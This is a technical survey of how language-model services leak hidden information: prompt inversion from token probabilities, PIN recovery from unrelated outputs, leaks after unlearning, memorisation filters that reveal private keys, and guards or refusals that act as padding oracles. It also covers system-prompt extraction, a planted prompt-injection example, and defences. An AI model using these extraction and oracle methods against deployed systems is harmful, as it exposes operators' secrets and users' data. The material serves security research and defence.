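Evidence from inside the network is less direct. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that models form a broad moral understanding before any refusal training and keep it afterwards. In some model families, the decision to refuse depends on only a narrow signal of harm. This is consistent with the idea that refusal training leaves most earlier knowledge in place, but the study examined moral understanding, so it doesn't establish that dangerous facts also survive.

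The reply is therefore largely right about what models retain. Someone who forces an answer from a strong model is probably drawing on real knowledge, especially if the question requires only recall. The leak is serious, but it isn't decryption, because the caller can't tell which sentences are true without checking them elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues noticed that different models gave similar answers to the same harmful question and took this as a sign of shared knowledge, but models trained on many of the same web pages could also share mistakes.

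In one part of the 2023 study, the researchers gave Llama 2 70B the names and locations of three of the paper's authors and forced it to state their email addresses. It got all three right. These answers were easy to check because an email address has one correct value, which its owner can confirm. In a second test, the model guessed a weak password that one of the three had used. Three people are far too few to estimate how often the technique would work.

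## Hidden prompts, secrets and unlearned facts in the probabilities

Researchers could check the three forced email addresses because each had one correct value. System prompts, PINs, unlearned facts and passages of training text can be checked for the same reason. Recovery rates in the published studies range from almost zero to more than half.

### Working back to a hidden prompt

A hidden system prompt also affects the output distribution. If it tells an assistant to answer in French, for example, French words become more likely. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether these effects contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt.

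They first tested how long a small change to a text keeps affecting the model's probabilities. They took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's distributions for the original and edited versions later in the text. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends mainly on the most likely tokens, can fall to zero as the text continues. But a bit-by-bit comparison of the probabilities still showed differences, because much of the information is in tokens the model would almost never pick.

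For the main experiment, the researchers trained a second network, an inverter, to predict a prompt from the distribution for the first token of the answer. They trained it on 2.33 million prompts and the distributions Llama 2 7B computed for them. The inverter received all 32,000 probabilities but not the model's weights. On prompts held back from training, it recovered 23.4% word for word from the chat version of the model and 26.6% from the base version.

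Another inverter, trained on the text of the chat model's answers, recovered no prompts exactly. Asking the chat model to reveal its prompt didn't work either. On the base model, however, the best of 20 such requests recovered 36.5% of the prompts, more than the inverter that used probabilities, so a caller didn't need probabilities there.

The method had limits. Exact recovery from the chat model fell to 8.2% for programming prompts and 6.6% for a set of conversational requests, both of which differed from the training data. The inverter also needed almost the whole distribution, so a list of the top 20 tokens would have been of little use. It also made mistakes with names. It kept the structure of one question but replaced Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* with Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, and the model's probabilities didn't favour either title. A codename is also a proper noun, so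 an inverter might recover most of the assistant's system prompt and still get "Heron" wrong.

An interface can leak a model's token probabilities without displaying them. In a simulation, Morris and colleagues used logit bias to reconstruct the probabilities from emitted tokens alone. This takes one query per bit of precision for each token in the vocabulary, or about 512,000 queries for 32,000 tokens at 16 bits. It would take far fewer if the interface displayed the probabilities.

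### Following the probabilities through an answer

The 2023 inverter used only one distribution per prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used up to 64 consecutive distributions in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*. This was practical because all of a model's logits come from the few thousand numbers in h, the property behind the 2024 attacks on model weights. The logprobs of a few thousand tokens therefore contain as much information as the whole distribution. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimated that about 4,600 values per step would be enough, instead of 100,277.

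Longer sequences help the inverter recover a prompt because models tend to repeat or paraphrase their prompts as they answer, so some parts of a prompt show up only after several tokens. In one example, the inverter could recover the word "afraid" once the model's answer mentioned "fear".

The table gives the share of prompts that each method recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat:

| What the inverter sees | Prompts like those in training | Programming prompts | Conversational requests |
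|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| Probabilities for one token | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Probabilities for up to 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

The text-only figures come from output2prompt, a 2024 method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov. It reached 21.1%, so the 2023 inverter scored zero on text because of its own weakness, not because text held too little information. Prompts can be recovered without seeing probabilities, but following them through the answer more than doubled the success rate on familiar prompts and more than tripled it on programming prompts.

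This advantage depended on training the inverter on the model it would be used against. When Nazir and colleagues applied an inverter trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, a model from another company, the text-only method did better. Llama 3 Instruct was also harder to invert than its predecessor, Llama 2 Chat, with exact recovery of 32.6% compared with 45.4% under the same setup.

System messages were much harder still to recover. The researchers scored these attempts by token F1, which combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct and the share of true tokens recovered into a score of up to 100. Their best inverter scored 88.9 on familiar prompts but only 38.3 and 34.1 on two public collections of system messages. Training it further on 50 examples from each collection raised these scores to 50.7 and 43.7. The researchers suspect that chat training makes models less likely to reveal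 system messages.

The attack needs the logprobs of several thousand specific tokens, so a list of 20 is not enough. At the time, a caller could get them from OpenAI's interface by combining logprobs with logit bias. Nazir and colleagues point out that removing logit bias blocks their method.

If the weights are public, however, an observer may need only text from the interface. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone with a copy of the model could recover prompts from its answers alone. They trained a small network to convert answers into a form from which the model could reconstruct the prompt. Using one answer per prompt from Llama 2 7B Chat, they recovered an average of 10.4% of user prompts exactly across eight datasets.

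For system prompts, Ye and colleagues used eight answers each and recovered 2 of 500 exactly (0.4%). But GPT-4o scored the reconstructions 94.2 out of 100. Text alone can therefore reveal what a system prompt is about, even when the exact wording stays hidden. GPT-3.5 wrote these prompts from descriptions of real chatbots, so the result may not carry over to prompts that companies write themselves. Ye and colleagues also note that some prompts can't be told apart by their answers, such as "3−1" and "1+1", which both produce "2".

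### A PIN in a list of random numbers

An observer who knows what form a secret takes can test candidates instead of writing the whole prompt from scratch, as an inverter must. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues did this in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) with four-digit PINs, of which there are only 10,000. They put a PIN in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, told the model not to reveal it, and asked for lists of random even numbers.

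The task is unrelated to the PIN, but the model computes every distribution from text that includes the PIN, so the PIN slightly changes the probability of each list. The researchers ranked the candidate PINs by how probable each would make the observed lists.

A made-up example shows how such slight changes add up. Suppose an observer knows that an assistant's codename is either Heron or Falcon. An ordinary answer, which need not mention either name, has a probability of 0.012 if the prompt contains "Heron" and 0.010 if it contains "Falcon". That answer favours Heron by only 1.2 to 1, but 20 independent answers that each favour it by the same factor give combined odds of 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1.

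To make sure that the model wasn't simply copying the PIN, Bhardwaj and colleagues discarded every list that contained it, a rearrangement of its digits, or a number that differed from it in one digit. They then used about 20 of the remaining lists for each of 50 PINs:

| Where the true PIN ranked among 10,000 | Number of PINs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 of 50 | 48% |
| In the top five | 36 of 50 | 72% |
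| In the top ten | 42 of 50 | 84% |

A random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. With only 50 PINs, the true rate of exact recovery could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 61%. In earlier tests on 12 other PINs, one to three lists were never enough to identify the PIN exactly.

This attack needed token probabilities, but the observer computed them on a separate copy of the same model, so hiding the service's logprobs wouldn't stop it. Someone without the weights couldn't carry out the attack in this form. When Bhardwaj and colleagues scored Qwen's lists with a different model, the results were much worse. The observer also had to know the prompt's wording, at least approximately, and that the secret had four digits.

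The leak also varied between models. In smaller tests of the full search, the researchers recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. They could still use a single list to identify which of six PINs was in the prompt, or whether there was none, with 59.1% accuracy for Phi and 44.3% for OLMo, compared with 14.3% by chance.

The answers also have to vary. When the researchers asked for whole numbers from 1 to 10, Qwen gave nearly the same list every time, and accuracy fell to chance. The model's reasoning mode was off and all the tasks involved numbers, so the study doesn't show whether a password made of letters would leak through ordinary prose.

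Warning the model that someone would audit its output for leaks helped only partly. With the ordinary instruction to keep the PIN secret, a single list was enough to identify the right one of five conditions 79.2% of the time. With the warning, this fell to 44.0%, still more than twice the 20% expected by chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend keeping credentials out of any prompt that shapes visible answers.

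The PIN case meets several conditions for a padding-oracle attack. The PIN stays fixed, the observer can keep asking, and the answers depend on the PIN. But a ranking, unlike valid padding, doesn't confirm a right guess. The top candidate was wrong for 26 of the 50 PINs, and the observer would need some other way to find out which, such as a keypad that allows five tries.

### Details the question left out

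Logits can also leak information that nobody marked as secret. In the experiment with yes-or-no questions about pictures, Fedzechkina and colleagues recovered an object's colour from the logits behind a one-word reply. A short list of logits revealed much less about the rest of the picture.

In one test, researchers asked the models about things other than people in ordinary photographs, then trained classifiers to tell whether each photo contained a person. The classifiers were right 93% to 94% of the time using the models' internal values, and 90% to 92% using several hundred of the top logits. When only the 20 highest values were visible for each reply, accuracy was at most 58% to 62%, depending on the model, against 50% by chance.

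The pattern was similar for the pictures of simple objects. With the top 20, the classifiers identified the size of the object mentioned in the question with 66% to 71% accuracy, against 50% by chance. For the colours, shapes, materials and sizes of background objects, accuracy was at most 57%, where chance was again 50%. The top 20 therefore contain some information about the object mentioned in the question but very little about the background objects.

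A single "yes" or "no" reply couldn't have revealed all this without its probabilities. The researchers suggest that a caller could get the same information by sampling many replies, but they didn't test this.

### Facts a model was supposed to forget

Developers use unlearning to remove private or copyrighted material because training a new model without it is expensive. They test the result by checking whether the model still answers questions about the removed facts correctly.

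Most of these tests use greedy decoding. Suppose that after unlearning, a model gives a wrong answer with 60% probability and the right one with 1% probability. A greedy test shows the same wrong answer every time, and the developer concludes that the fact is gone. But most chatbots sample their answers, and users can ask again. The chance of at least one leak is about 10% in 10 independent samples, about 63% in 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% in 300.

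Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, turned this idea into a measure:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, S₂, … Sₖ)]

Each S is a score from 0 to 1 for how well one sampled answer matches the true one, and E is the average over repeated draws. The measure is therefore the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. When every score is either 0 or 1, the measure is the probability that at least one of the k answers leaks the fact.

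The researchers applied it to several unlearning methods. One of their tests used a benchmark called TOFU, which contains questions about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark's own training data. Developers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 20. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question from a small Llama model, and another model judged whether an answer implied the true one:

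| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| After unlearning with NPO, a common method | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| After unlearning with RULE, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Trained without the 20 authors | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |

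The average chance of a leak per answer for NPO is 20.6%, but some facts must leak readily and others rarely or never. If every question had the same 20.6% chance, 20 answers would be enough for a 99% chance of a leak. The actual figure after 128 answers was 74.5%.

The model in the last row had never seen the 20 authors, but it still gave a matching answer to 62.2% of the questions at least once in 128 tries. Many of the questions, such as which field an author writes about, presumably have only a few plausible answers, so a model that keeps guessing will often hit the right one. NPO's 74.5% is only about 12 percentage points above the 62.2% baseline, and BLUR-NPO scored below it.

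An example from another benchmark, based on news articles, shows the same problem. The question was which number would replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. The most likely answers from three unlearned models had nothing to do with buses. Among 64 samples, each model gave the correct number, 669, at least once, but a model trained without the article did too.

Someone reading 64 different answers also can't tell which one is true without the answer key the researchers had. Leak@k measures whether a fact can appear in the output, so a caller who doesn't already know the fact may learn much less than the score suggests.

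RULE samples the model's answers during unlearning and trains the model against those that leak. The resulting model has probably learned to avoid the right answers, because its score of 4.1% is far below that of the model without the knowledge. A low score can also mean that a model is broken. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, a model unlearned with NPO showed no leaks in free-form answers because it produced gibberish.

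None of these leaks required visible probabilities, since Reisizadeh and colleagues needed only sampled text. Visible probabilities would let a developer who knows the true answer test for it with much less work, but only one wording at a time.

On TOFU, the leak grew quickly with the number of answers when the models sampled from all tokens, but hardly grew when they sampled only from a small set of the most likely ones.

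### The cost of extracting a training passage

Repeated sampling works on memorised training text too. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, measure the risk as a cost, much as cryptographers rate a cipher by the work needed to break it. An interface satisfies what they call (l, b)-inextractability if making it emit any protected run of l tokens takes at least 2ᵇ queries on average. If p is the highest probability that a single query produces such a run, then

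b = −log₂ p

A probability of 1 in 1,024 gives b = 10. The quotation from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 completed about 35% of the time has a b of at most 1.5.

The difficulty is that p depends on how the system samples. Callers can often change the temperature or limit the choice to the top few tokens, and a setting that makes one passage more likely can make another impossible. Liu and colleagues avoid testing every setting by using ranks. If the true next token is the r-th most likely, its probability can't be higher than 1/r, because r − 1 other tokens are at least as likely. Neither temperature nor a cut-off changes the order of the tokens that remain, so the limit holds for all such settings. For a whole passage,

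p ≤ 1/r₁ × 1/r₂ × … × 1/rₗ

For a five-word phrase whose tokens rank first, first, second, first and third, the limit is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so reproducing it takes at least six tries on average. If every token ranks first, greedy decoding reproduces the passage on the first try, and b is 0.

The researchers tested the measure on two open models, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and simulated an interface that shows the top 20 probabilities. For comparison, they estimated how hard it would be to guess ten-token runs of web text with a different language model. For many runs, b was about 10 for someone guessing with that model and nearly 0 for someone with access to Llama. Form emails and other repetitive texts were easy to extract. So were some highly unusual texts, because few continuations were plausible once their openings were known.

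Some passages outside the training data were also easy to extract, so an exact match doesn't prove that a model trained on the text. Developers sometimes rely on differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single record can change the model. Liu and colleagues proved that this doesn't guarantee a low extraction risk, because it limits how much one record can change a passage's probability, but not how high that probability can be.

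Detecting that a text was in the training data is different from extracting it, as two invented cases show. Suppose a model completes a standard legal notice with a probability of 0.90 if the notice was in its training data and 0.89 if it wasn't. Nobody could tell from the probability whether the model had trained on the notice, but almost any caller could extract it. Now suppose training raises the probability of a phone number from one in a billion to one in a million. The thousandfold increase is strong evidence that the phone number was in the data, but extracting it would still take about a million queries.

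The measure describes a worst case, in which the attacker already has the passage and can pick the best settings for it. A real attacker doesn't know the rank of the next true token, so an attack usually takes more effort than the measure estimates. Liu and colleagues didn't test live services.

A caller can extract a passage without seeing any probabilities, because the model emits it as text. Visible probabilities can reduce the number of queries needed by showing which continuations are worth pursuing. The estimated risk rises with the length of the visible list, because the calculation uses 1/r for tokens on the list and the model's ordinary, lower probability for the rest. A filter that blocks memorised passages would keep the text from appearing, but the block can also reveal information.

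## When the act of blocking gives the answer away

A filter that blocks memorised passages has to compare the model's text with the training data. Its decisions depend on that data, so someone who sees which text gets through can learn about the training set even if the service hides every probability. Of all the leaks in language models, this one is closest to the padding oracle, because in both cases the caller learns only whether the system accepted something.

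### What a memorisation filter lets through

Ippolito and colleagues designed memorization-free decoding, a filter that blocks any token that would complete a run of tokens found in the training data. The developer has to choose a run length that is long enough to allow common phrases but short enough to stop the model from copying short passages. Ippolito and colleagues used runs of ten tokens.

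The filter never lets through a run of ten tokens that it has stored. Developers want this guarantee, but it also means that any ten-token run that appears in the output isn't in the stored data.

Suppose a publisher trains an assistant on an unpublished cookbook and uses a filter to block every ten-token run from it. A rival suspects that the book contains a particular sentence about plum jam with cardamom. If the assistant writes that sentence, it isn't in the book. If the assistant keeps producing other words at the same point, the filter may have blocked the sentence, or the model may have given another wording a higher probability.

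How much the rival can conclude also depends on how the publisher built the filter. The 1.6-gigabyte filter from the 2022 study held only runs that occur more than once, so a passage that appears once in the training data could still get through. Storing every run, which took 40.5 gigabytes, prevents this. A Bloom filter also occasionally blocks a run that isn't in the data, so even if the rival is certain that a sentence was blocked, that doesn't quite prove the book contains it.

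Without a filter, it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes this to the size of the training sets and the overlap in how models treat seen and unseen text. A memorisation filter makes a text harder to extract but can make its presence in the training data easier to detect.

### From a blocked passage to a private key

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues turned this weakness into working attacks in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They studied cases in which probing the system around a model reveals much more than probing the model alone would. They compare these leaks to the error reports that Vaudenay and Bleichenbacher exploited, and their method to impossible differential cryptanalysis, in which an analyst rules out a guess about a cipher's internal state by observing an output that the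 guess would make impossible.

One of their targets was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers and had an optional filter to block copies of public code. The researchers had only ordinary access to the service, and GitHub hadn't published how the filter worked. They took changes to tqdm, a popular Python library, from different dates and checked which ones Copilot could write with the filter on. It could write every change made after October 2021, but only some of the older ones. The researchers concluded that Copilot's training data ended that month, which matched the cutoff of other OpenAI models at the time.

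The code was public, so the experiment put nobody's secrets at risk. It showed that the method worked on a commercial service even though the researchers couldn't inspect its filter, which probably looked for approximate rather than exact matches.

To find out whether real secrets could leak this way, Debenedetti and colleagues simulated an attack on three versions of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, with a filter that blocked any 20-token run found in the training data. They added 1,000 OpenSSH private keys, which people use to log in to remote computers, to the filter but didn't train the models on them. The attacker could send any text and read the output, and knew how the filter worked and the standard line at the top of every such key file.

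| Size of the model | Keys recovered | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 90.3% | 376,000 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 90.0% | 338,000 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | 89.8% | 344,000 |

The attack recovered each key one token at a time, so the total number of tries was the sum of the tries for each token rather than their product, as with the bytes of an encrypted block. The filter's behaviour showed with more than 99.9% accuracy whether a candidate for the next token was right. Because more than 10,000 different tokens can come next in a key, some wrong candidates still looked right, but choosing one eventually led to a point where no further token fitted.

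Model size made almost no difference because only the filter contained the keys. The filter, which was meant to stop private keys from being revealed, was therefore the only place they could leak from.

The simulation assumed a filter that stores everything. A filter that stores only repeated passages wouldn't contain a key that appears once in the training data, so an attacker couldn't recover the key from it. The simulation also assumed that the attacker could send hundreds of thousands of closely related queries for each key without being cut off.

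Differential privacy doesn't prevent this leak. It applies to the model's training, whereas the filter's decision about a passage depends entirely on whether the passage is on its list. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a developer could train a model with a mathematical privacy guarantee and lose the guarantee by adding the filter.

A block can also reveal what other users have sent. Some proposed defences keep a record of everyone's queries and reject any new query that closely resembles an earlier one, since attackers often send many slight variations of the same query. Debenedetti and colleagues tested one such defence for an image classifier. They submitted 1,000 pictures as ordinary users would, then checked whether the defence would reject those pictures and 1,000 others. It rejected all of the first group and none of the second, so anyone with a copy of a picture could find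 out whether someone else had submitted it. They note a similar problem with tools that detect AI-written text by keeping a record of everything a model has produced.

The Copilot result describes the service as it was in 2023, when its training data was already about two years old. GPT-Neo continues whatever text it receives, but the newest Claude and Gemini models no longer accept prefill. A caller can still ask a chat model to write a particular sentence, but the model may decline or reword it, which makes a missing sentence harder to interpret. Despite these changes, whenever a filter with a complete list lets text through, it still reveals that the text isn't on the list.

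### "Structurally a padding oracle"

More recent work applies the same idea to secrets a model can see while it is working. In August 2026, Suto presented the poster *Block Means Yes* at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The poster concerns AI agents, models that can use tools and read documents, that have access to a secret. A guard (an output check) blocks any response that would reveal the secret.

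According to the poster's abstract, the guard can work as intended and still leak the secret. Each decision to block or allow a response gives the attacker one bit about the secret, in answer to a question the attacker chose. Suto calls this "structurally a padding oracle". The guard's instructions don't have to contain the secret, because the guard judges a response from an agent that can see it.

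The public evidence for this is thin. The one-paragraph abstract on the poster's page doesn't name the models or the guard and gives no success rates or query counts. AI Village, which ran the session, scheduled the poster for one hour on 8 August and adds poster files to its archive as authors submit them. The poster may not report a finished study, because AI Village's *Call for Posters* (2026) invited in-progress research, negative results and threat models.

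The argument is valid without data. If a guard's decision depends on a secret, and a caller can see the decision and influence what the guard judges, the decision carries information about the secret. The abstract doesn't establish how often real guards meet these conditions or how reliable their decisions are.

### Refusing to repeat part of a secret

A small experiment published in November 2026 found this kind of signal in some models. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models to protect it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into revealing the code and succeeded with 296, so an attacker wouldn't need an oracle against most models.

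In an appendix, the researchers tested whether a refusal alone gives anything away. They sent three models three versions of a routine request, 20 times each. One version contained nothing from the code, one contained three characters from it, and one contained the same three characters with the capital changed to lower case.

| Model | Refusals with nothing from the code | Refusals with three characters of the code | Refusals with the capital changed |
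|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The system prompt told the models not to confirm or deny guesses about the code. But if a model refuses only when a guess is right, the refusal confirms the guess. MiMo sometimes revealed even more by leaving out only the matching characters and adding that they overlapped with something confidential. DeepSeek refused without mentioning the code.

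The models wrote these refusals themselves, without the separate guard that Suto's example depends on. A model that has learned to protect a secret can therefore produce the same kind of signal as an output check.

Serpa and colleagues describe this as one observed case, not a systematic study. They tested a single fragment of a code they already knew, and didn't try to recover an unknown one. Twenty attempts are also too few to rule out refusals by Gemini, because a model that refused 14% of the time would have about a 5% chance of no refusals in 20 tries.

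An explanation can help an attacker more than a bare refusal does. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which cites Vaudenay on this point, studies guards that block an agent's harmful actions rather than protect a secret. In its main example, a tenant asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to send the money to a different account, and the guard blocks the payment. If the guard's message explains that a recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the attacker can forge a second record. If the message says only that the request can't be completed, the attacker learns little, but the tenant's rent payment still isn't adjusted.

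In one comparison, attackers who could read every message succeeded 30.3% of the time against a guard that gave no explanation. Explanations based on hand-written rules raised this to 39.3%. Explanations that the researchers had refined by testing them against a simulated attacker raised it only to 31.1%, so the extra risk came from what the messages disclosed rather than from giving an explanation at all.

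### What a service returns when it refuses

A caller can use a guard's decision only if they can recognise it. According to Mindgard, an AI security company, a block can arrive as an error code, a special header, an explanation, or an ordinary reply such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which looks just like a refusal by the model. However, *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) found that an outsider can usually tell the two kinds of refusal apart from the system's behaviour.

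Some services make the decision explicit. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when one of the company's safety classifiers declines a request. The service returns a normal response, not an error, with a code that marks it as a refusal. The response usually also names one of five policy areas:

- cyber harm
- biological harm
- help with developing competing AI models
- attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
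- anything else that the usage policy restricts

According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5, refusals by the model itself carry the same code as classifier blocks, but the policy area field identifies the classifier behind a block. The field is empty if a refusal doesn't belong to a named area. Otherwise, the response also includes a short explanation, though its wording can change.

This is more than the service used to return. Anthropic's earlier documentation, for the Claude 4 models, describes a refusal code with no message.

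These details help developers when a classifier mistakenly blocks harmless work on computer security or biology. A developer who knows the policy area can send the request to another Claude model. The service can also do this automatically, in which case the response records which model declined, which one answered and the policy area, if there is one. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the unfinished text when that happens.

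None of this shows that a secret leaks. The classifiers check whether an exchange falls under one of Anthropic's policies. An assistant revealing a project's codename, such as "Heron", wouldn't fall under any of them, so the refusal code couldn't help anyone guess the name. The code would leak a secret only if it depended on something the caller wasn't supposed to know.

Repeated refusals can reveal something about the classifier. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports that outsiders can closely approximate a guard's rules by observing its decisions, but those rules are different from a secret in a customer's prompt.

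Anthropic has made repeated probing more expensive. A refusal before any output is normally free, but the company charges for it in three of the five areas: biological harm, competing models and internal reasoning. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it chose areas where its classifiers rarely flag harmless requests. All refusals, billed or not, count towards the customer's rate limit.

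### How much one answer can reveal

A decision with two possible outcomes carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely options. A four-digit PIN is one of 10,000 possibilities, so identifying it takes

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits

Thirteen yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹³ = 8,192 possibilities, too few to cover every PIN, while 14 can distinguish up to 16,384. Any method that always finds the PIN therefore needs at least 14 answers in the worst case.

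This is a lower limit, reached only if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, such as asking whether a number is below 5,000 and then whether it is below 2,500. A guard that blocks only responses containing the whole PIN wouldn't answer such questions, because its decisions would show only whether one particular PIN was right. The first decision would provide about 0.0015 bits on average, since the guess is almost certain to be wrong.

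| What each answer settles | Most answers needed to find a four-digit PIN |
|---|---|
| Which half of the remaining candidates contains the PIN | 14 |
| Whether one digit is right | 36 |
| Whether the whole PIN is right | 9,999 |

Published attacks also need far more answers than the minimum. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a byte, but Vaudenay's attack takes about 128 tries per byte because each try tests one value instead of half of them. The gap was wider for the private keys in the GPT-Neo simulation. A random string as long as one of those keys holds a few thousand bits, and the attack needed roughly a hundred queries per bit.

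These counts apply when every answer is correct. Suppose a guard blocks only 40% of the responses it should, the rate at which MiMo refused, and never blocks one by mistake. Each answer then carries only about 0.24 bits, even if the question splits the candidates in half. A block is conclusive, but the lack of one could mean that the guard missed something. A service may also limit the number of attempts, or block responses for reasons unrelated to the secret.

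An attacker might also need fewer than 14 answers if the reply contains more than a yes or no. Anthropic's refusal field has seven outcomes: five policy areas, a refusal with no named area, and no refusal. Seven outcomes can carry up to 2.8 bits, although here they describe the policy decision, not a secret. A written explanation, like MiMo's remark about the missing characters, can carry much more.

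Visible probabilities can reveal far more in each reply. Naming one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits, so the top entry in a list of likely tokens can reveal "Heron" in a single reply. The other 19 entries and the logprobs add more data at every step, but most of it may have little to do with the secret. In the PIN study by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a whole list of random numbers still pointed to the wrong one of five possibilities (four PINs or none) about 23% of the time.

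## Defences and what each one leaves open

If one list of token probabilities can give away a codename, the simplest defence is not to return the list.

### Showing the caller less

A provider that returns no logprobs closes the leak in the "Heron" example, because the decoding filter already keeps the name out of the text. A provider can also round the probabilities or shorten the list. Rounding to the nearest tenth wouldn't help here, since 0.70 and 0.20 don't change and "Heron" still ranks first. A shorter list protects information that is spread over many tokens, such as the background objects in the picture experiment, but not a secret in the first entry.

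Hiding token probabilities protects some kinds of hidden prompt more than others. On familiar user prompts, Nazir and colleagues more than doubled the exact recovery rate by using probabilities instead of text alone. The advantage was smaller on system messages, the prompts operators usually want to hide. On the two public collections, the inverter that used probabilities had token F1 scores of 38.3 and 34.1, compared with 25.3 and 32.2 for the text-only method. The difference on the second collection is within the margin of error, so hiding the probabilities would have given little protection there.

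Removing logit bias stops callers from reconstructing scores that the interface doesn't show, but developers lose a simple way to ban or favour a word. Removing prefill stops callers from writing the opening of an answer. It doesn't stop a model from occasionally starting a harmful answer by itself, so someone who asks often enough may still get one.

Withholding logprobs mostly hurts customers who use them for ordinary purposes. A company that sorts 10,000 complaints a day could use logprobs to pass only the doubtful ones to its staff. Without them, it could ask the model about each complaint 100 times and count the answers, but that would take a million requests a day and give only rough estimates. The company would also find it harder to check the model's calibration, meaning whether answers with a probability of 90% are right about 90% of the time.

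Auditors also lose a way to measure memorisation and to detect unannounced changes to a model.

### Checking before anything leaves

A service that returns probabilities can compute them after its decoding filter has acted. "Heron" then drops out of the returned list, and because softmax scales up the remaining probabilities, there is no visible gap. But the list now overstates the model's confidence, giving "confidential" a probability of 0.67 when the model computed 0.20. The filter also removes only the tokens on its blocklist, so the model could still describe the project as named after a grey wading bird.

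An output check can't assess text until the model has written it, which conflicts with streaming, the common practice of displaying an answer while the model is still writing it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to language models through Bedrock, which has an output check called Guardrails. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to combine the check with streaming. By default, the service holds back one or more pieces of the answer and scans them before sending them on, which delays the text slightly.

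In the other mode, called asynchronous, the service sends each piece immediately and scans it in the background. If the scan finds something inappropriate, the service blocks the pieces that follow, but the user may already have seen the earlier ones. AWS warns of this and says that asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information. Masking replaces something like a phone number with a label, which doesn't help once the number is on the user's screen. In 2023, Microsoft announced a similar option for its Azure OpenAI service that returns text without holding it back.

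In cryptographic terms, asynchronous mode releases unverified plaintext, for the same reason that some streaming systems pass on decrypted data early. Cutting off a harmful essay after a sentence or two may prevent most of the damage, but cutting off an answer does not protect a short secret. "The project is called Heron" is only 27 characters long, so the whole secret could be released before the scan finishes.

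Even when the service holds text back, the size of the pieces matters. For agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default of one check every 50 characters, which developers can change. With an interval of three characters, "Heron" would be split between pieces, and checking each piece alone would miss the whole name. Longer intervals avoid some of these splits and need fewer checks, but the user waits longer for each piece.

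### Refusals that give nothing away

When a check withholds text, the caller can still see that it intervened. Microsoft's filter returns an error when it rejects a prompt, and marks an answer with the code "content_filter" when it removes part of the answer. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the service replaces detected content with a preset message or masks it with identifiers. These signals are useful to developers, and they reveal no secret as long as the check looks only for harmful content.

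If the decision to refuse depends on a secret, a service could give the same refusal whatever the reason, much as TLS libraries began sending one error for every failure. Attackers then can't learn anything from a stated reason, but they can still tell a refusal from an answer.

In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) tried to remove that difference too. They first demonstrated the problem with an email-drafting assistant whose system prompt limited it to 100 words. One version of their defence returned nothing whenever it detected a leak. When they asked the assistant to repeat a sentence containing a guessed word limit, it complied if the guess was far off but returned nothing if the guess was close to 100, which revealed the limit.

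In the full version, the service discards a leaking answer and generates another with a dummy prompt in place of the real one. The dummy has about the same length and language as the real prompt but contains only general instructions. With this change, the assistant repeated the sentence regardless of the guess, so the caller learned nothing from its reaction.

The defence also has to recognise a leak, which is difficult when an answer paraphrases or translates the prompt. Jiang and colleagues avoid comparing the wording. They compute the average logprob of an answer's tokens, given the secret prompt and the question:

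M = (1/n) × [log P(r₁ | prompt, question) + … + log P(rₙ | prompt, question, r₁ … rₙ₋₁)]

Here r₁ to rₙ are the tokens of the answer. Beforehand, the operator collects typical values of M for answers written with the prompt and for answers written without it. The test compares how common the observed value is in each group:

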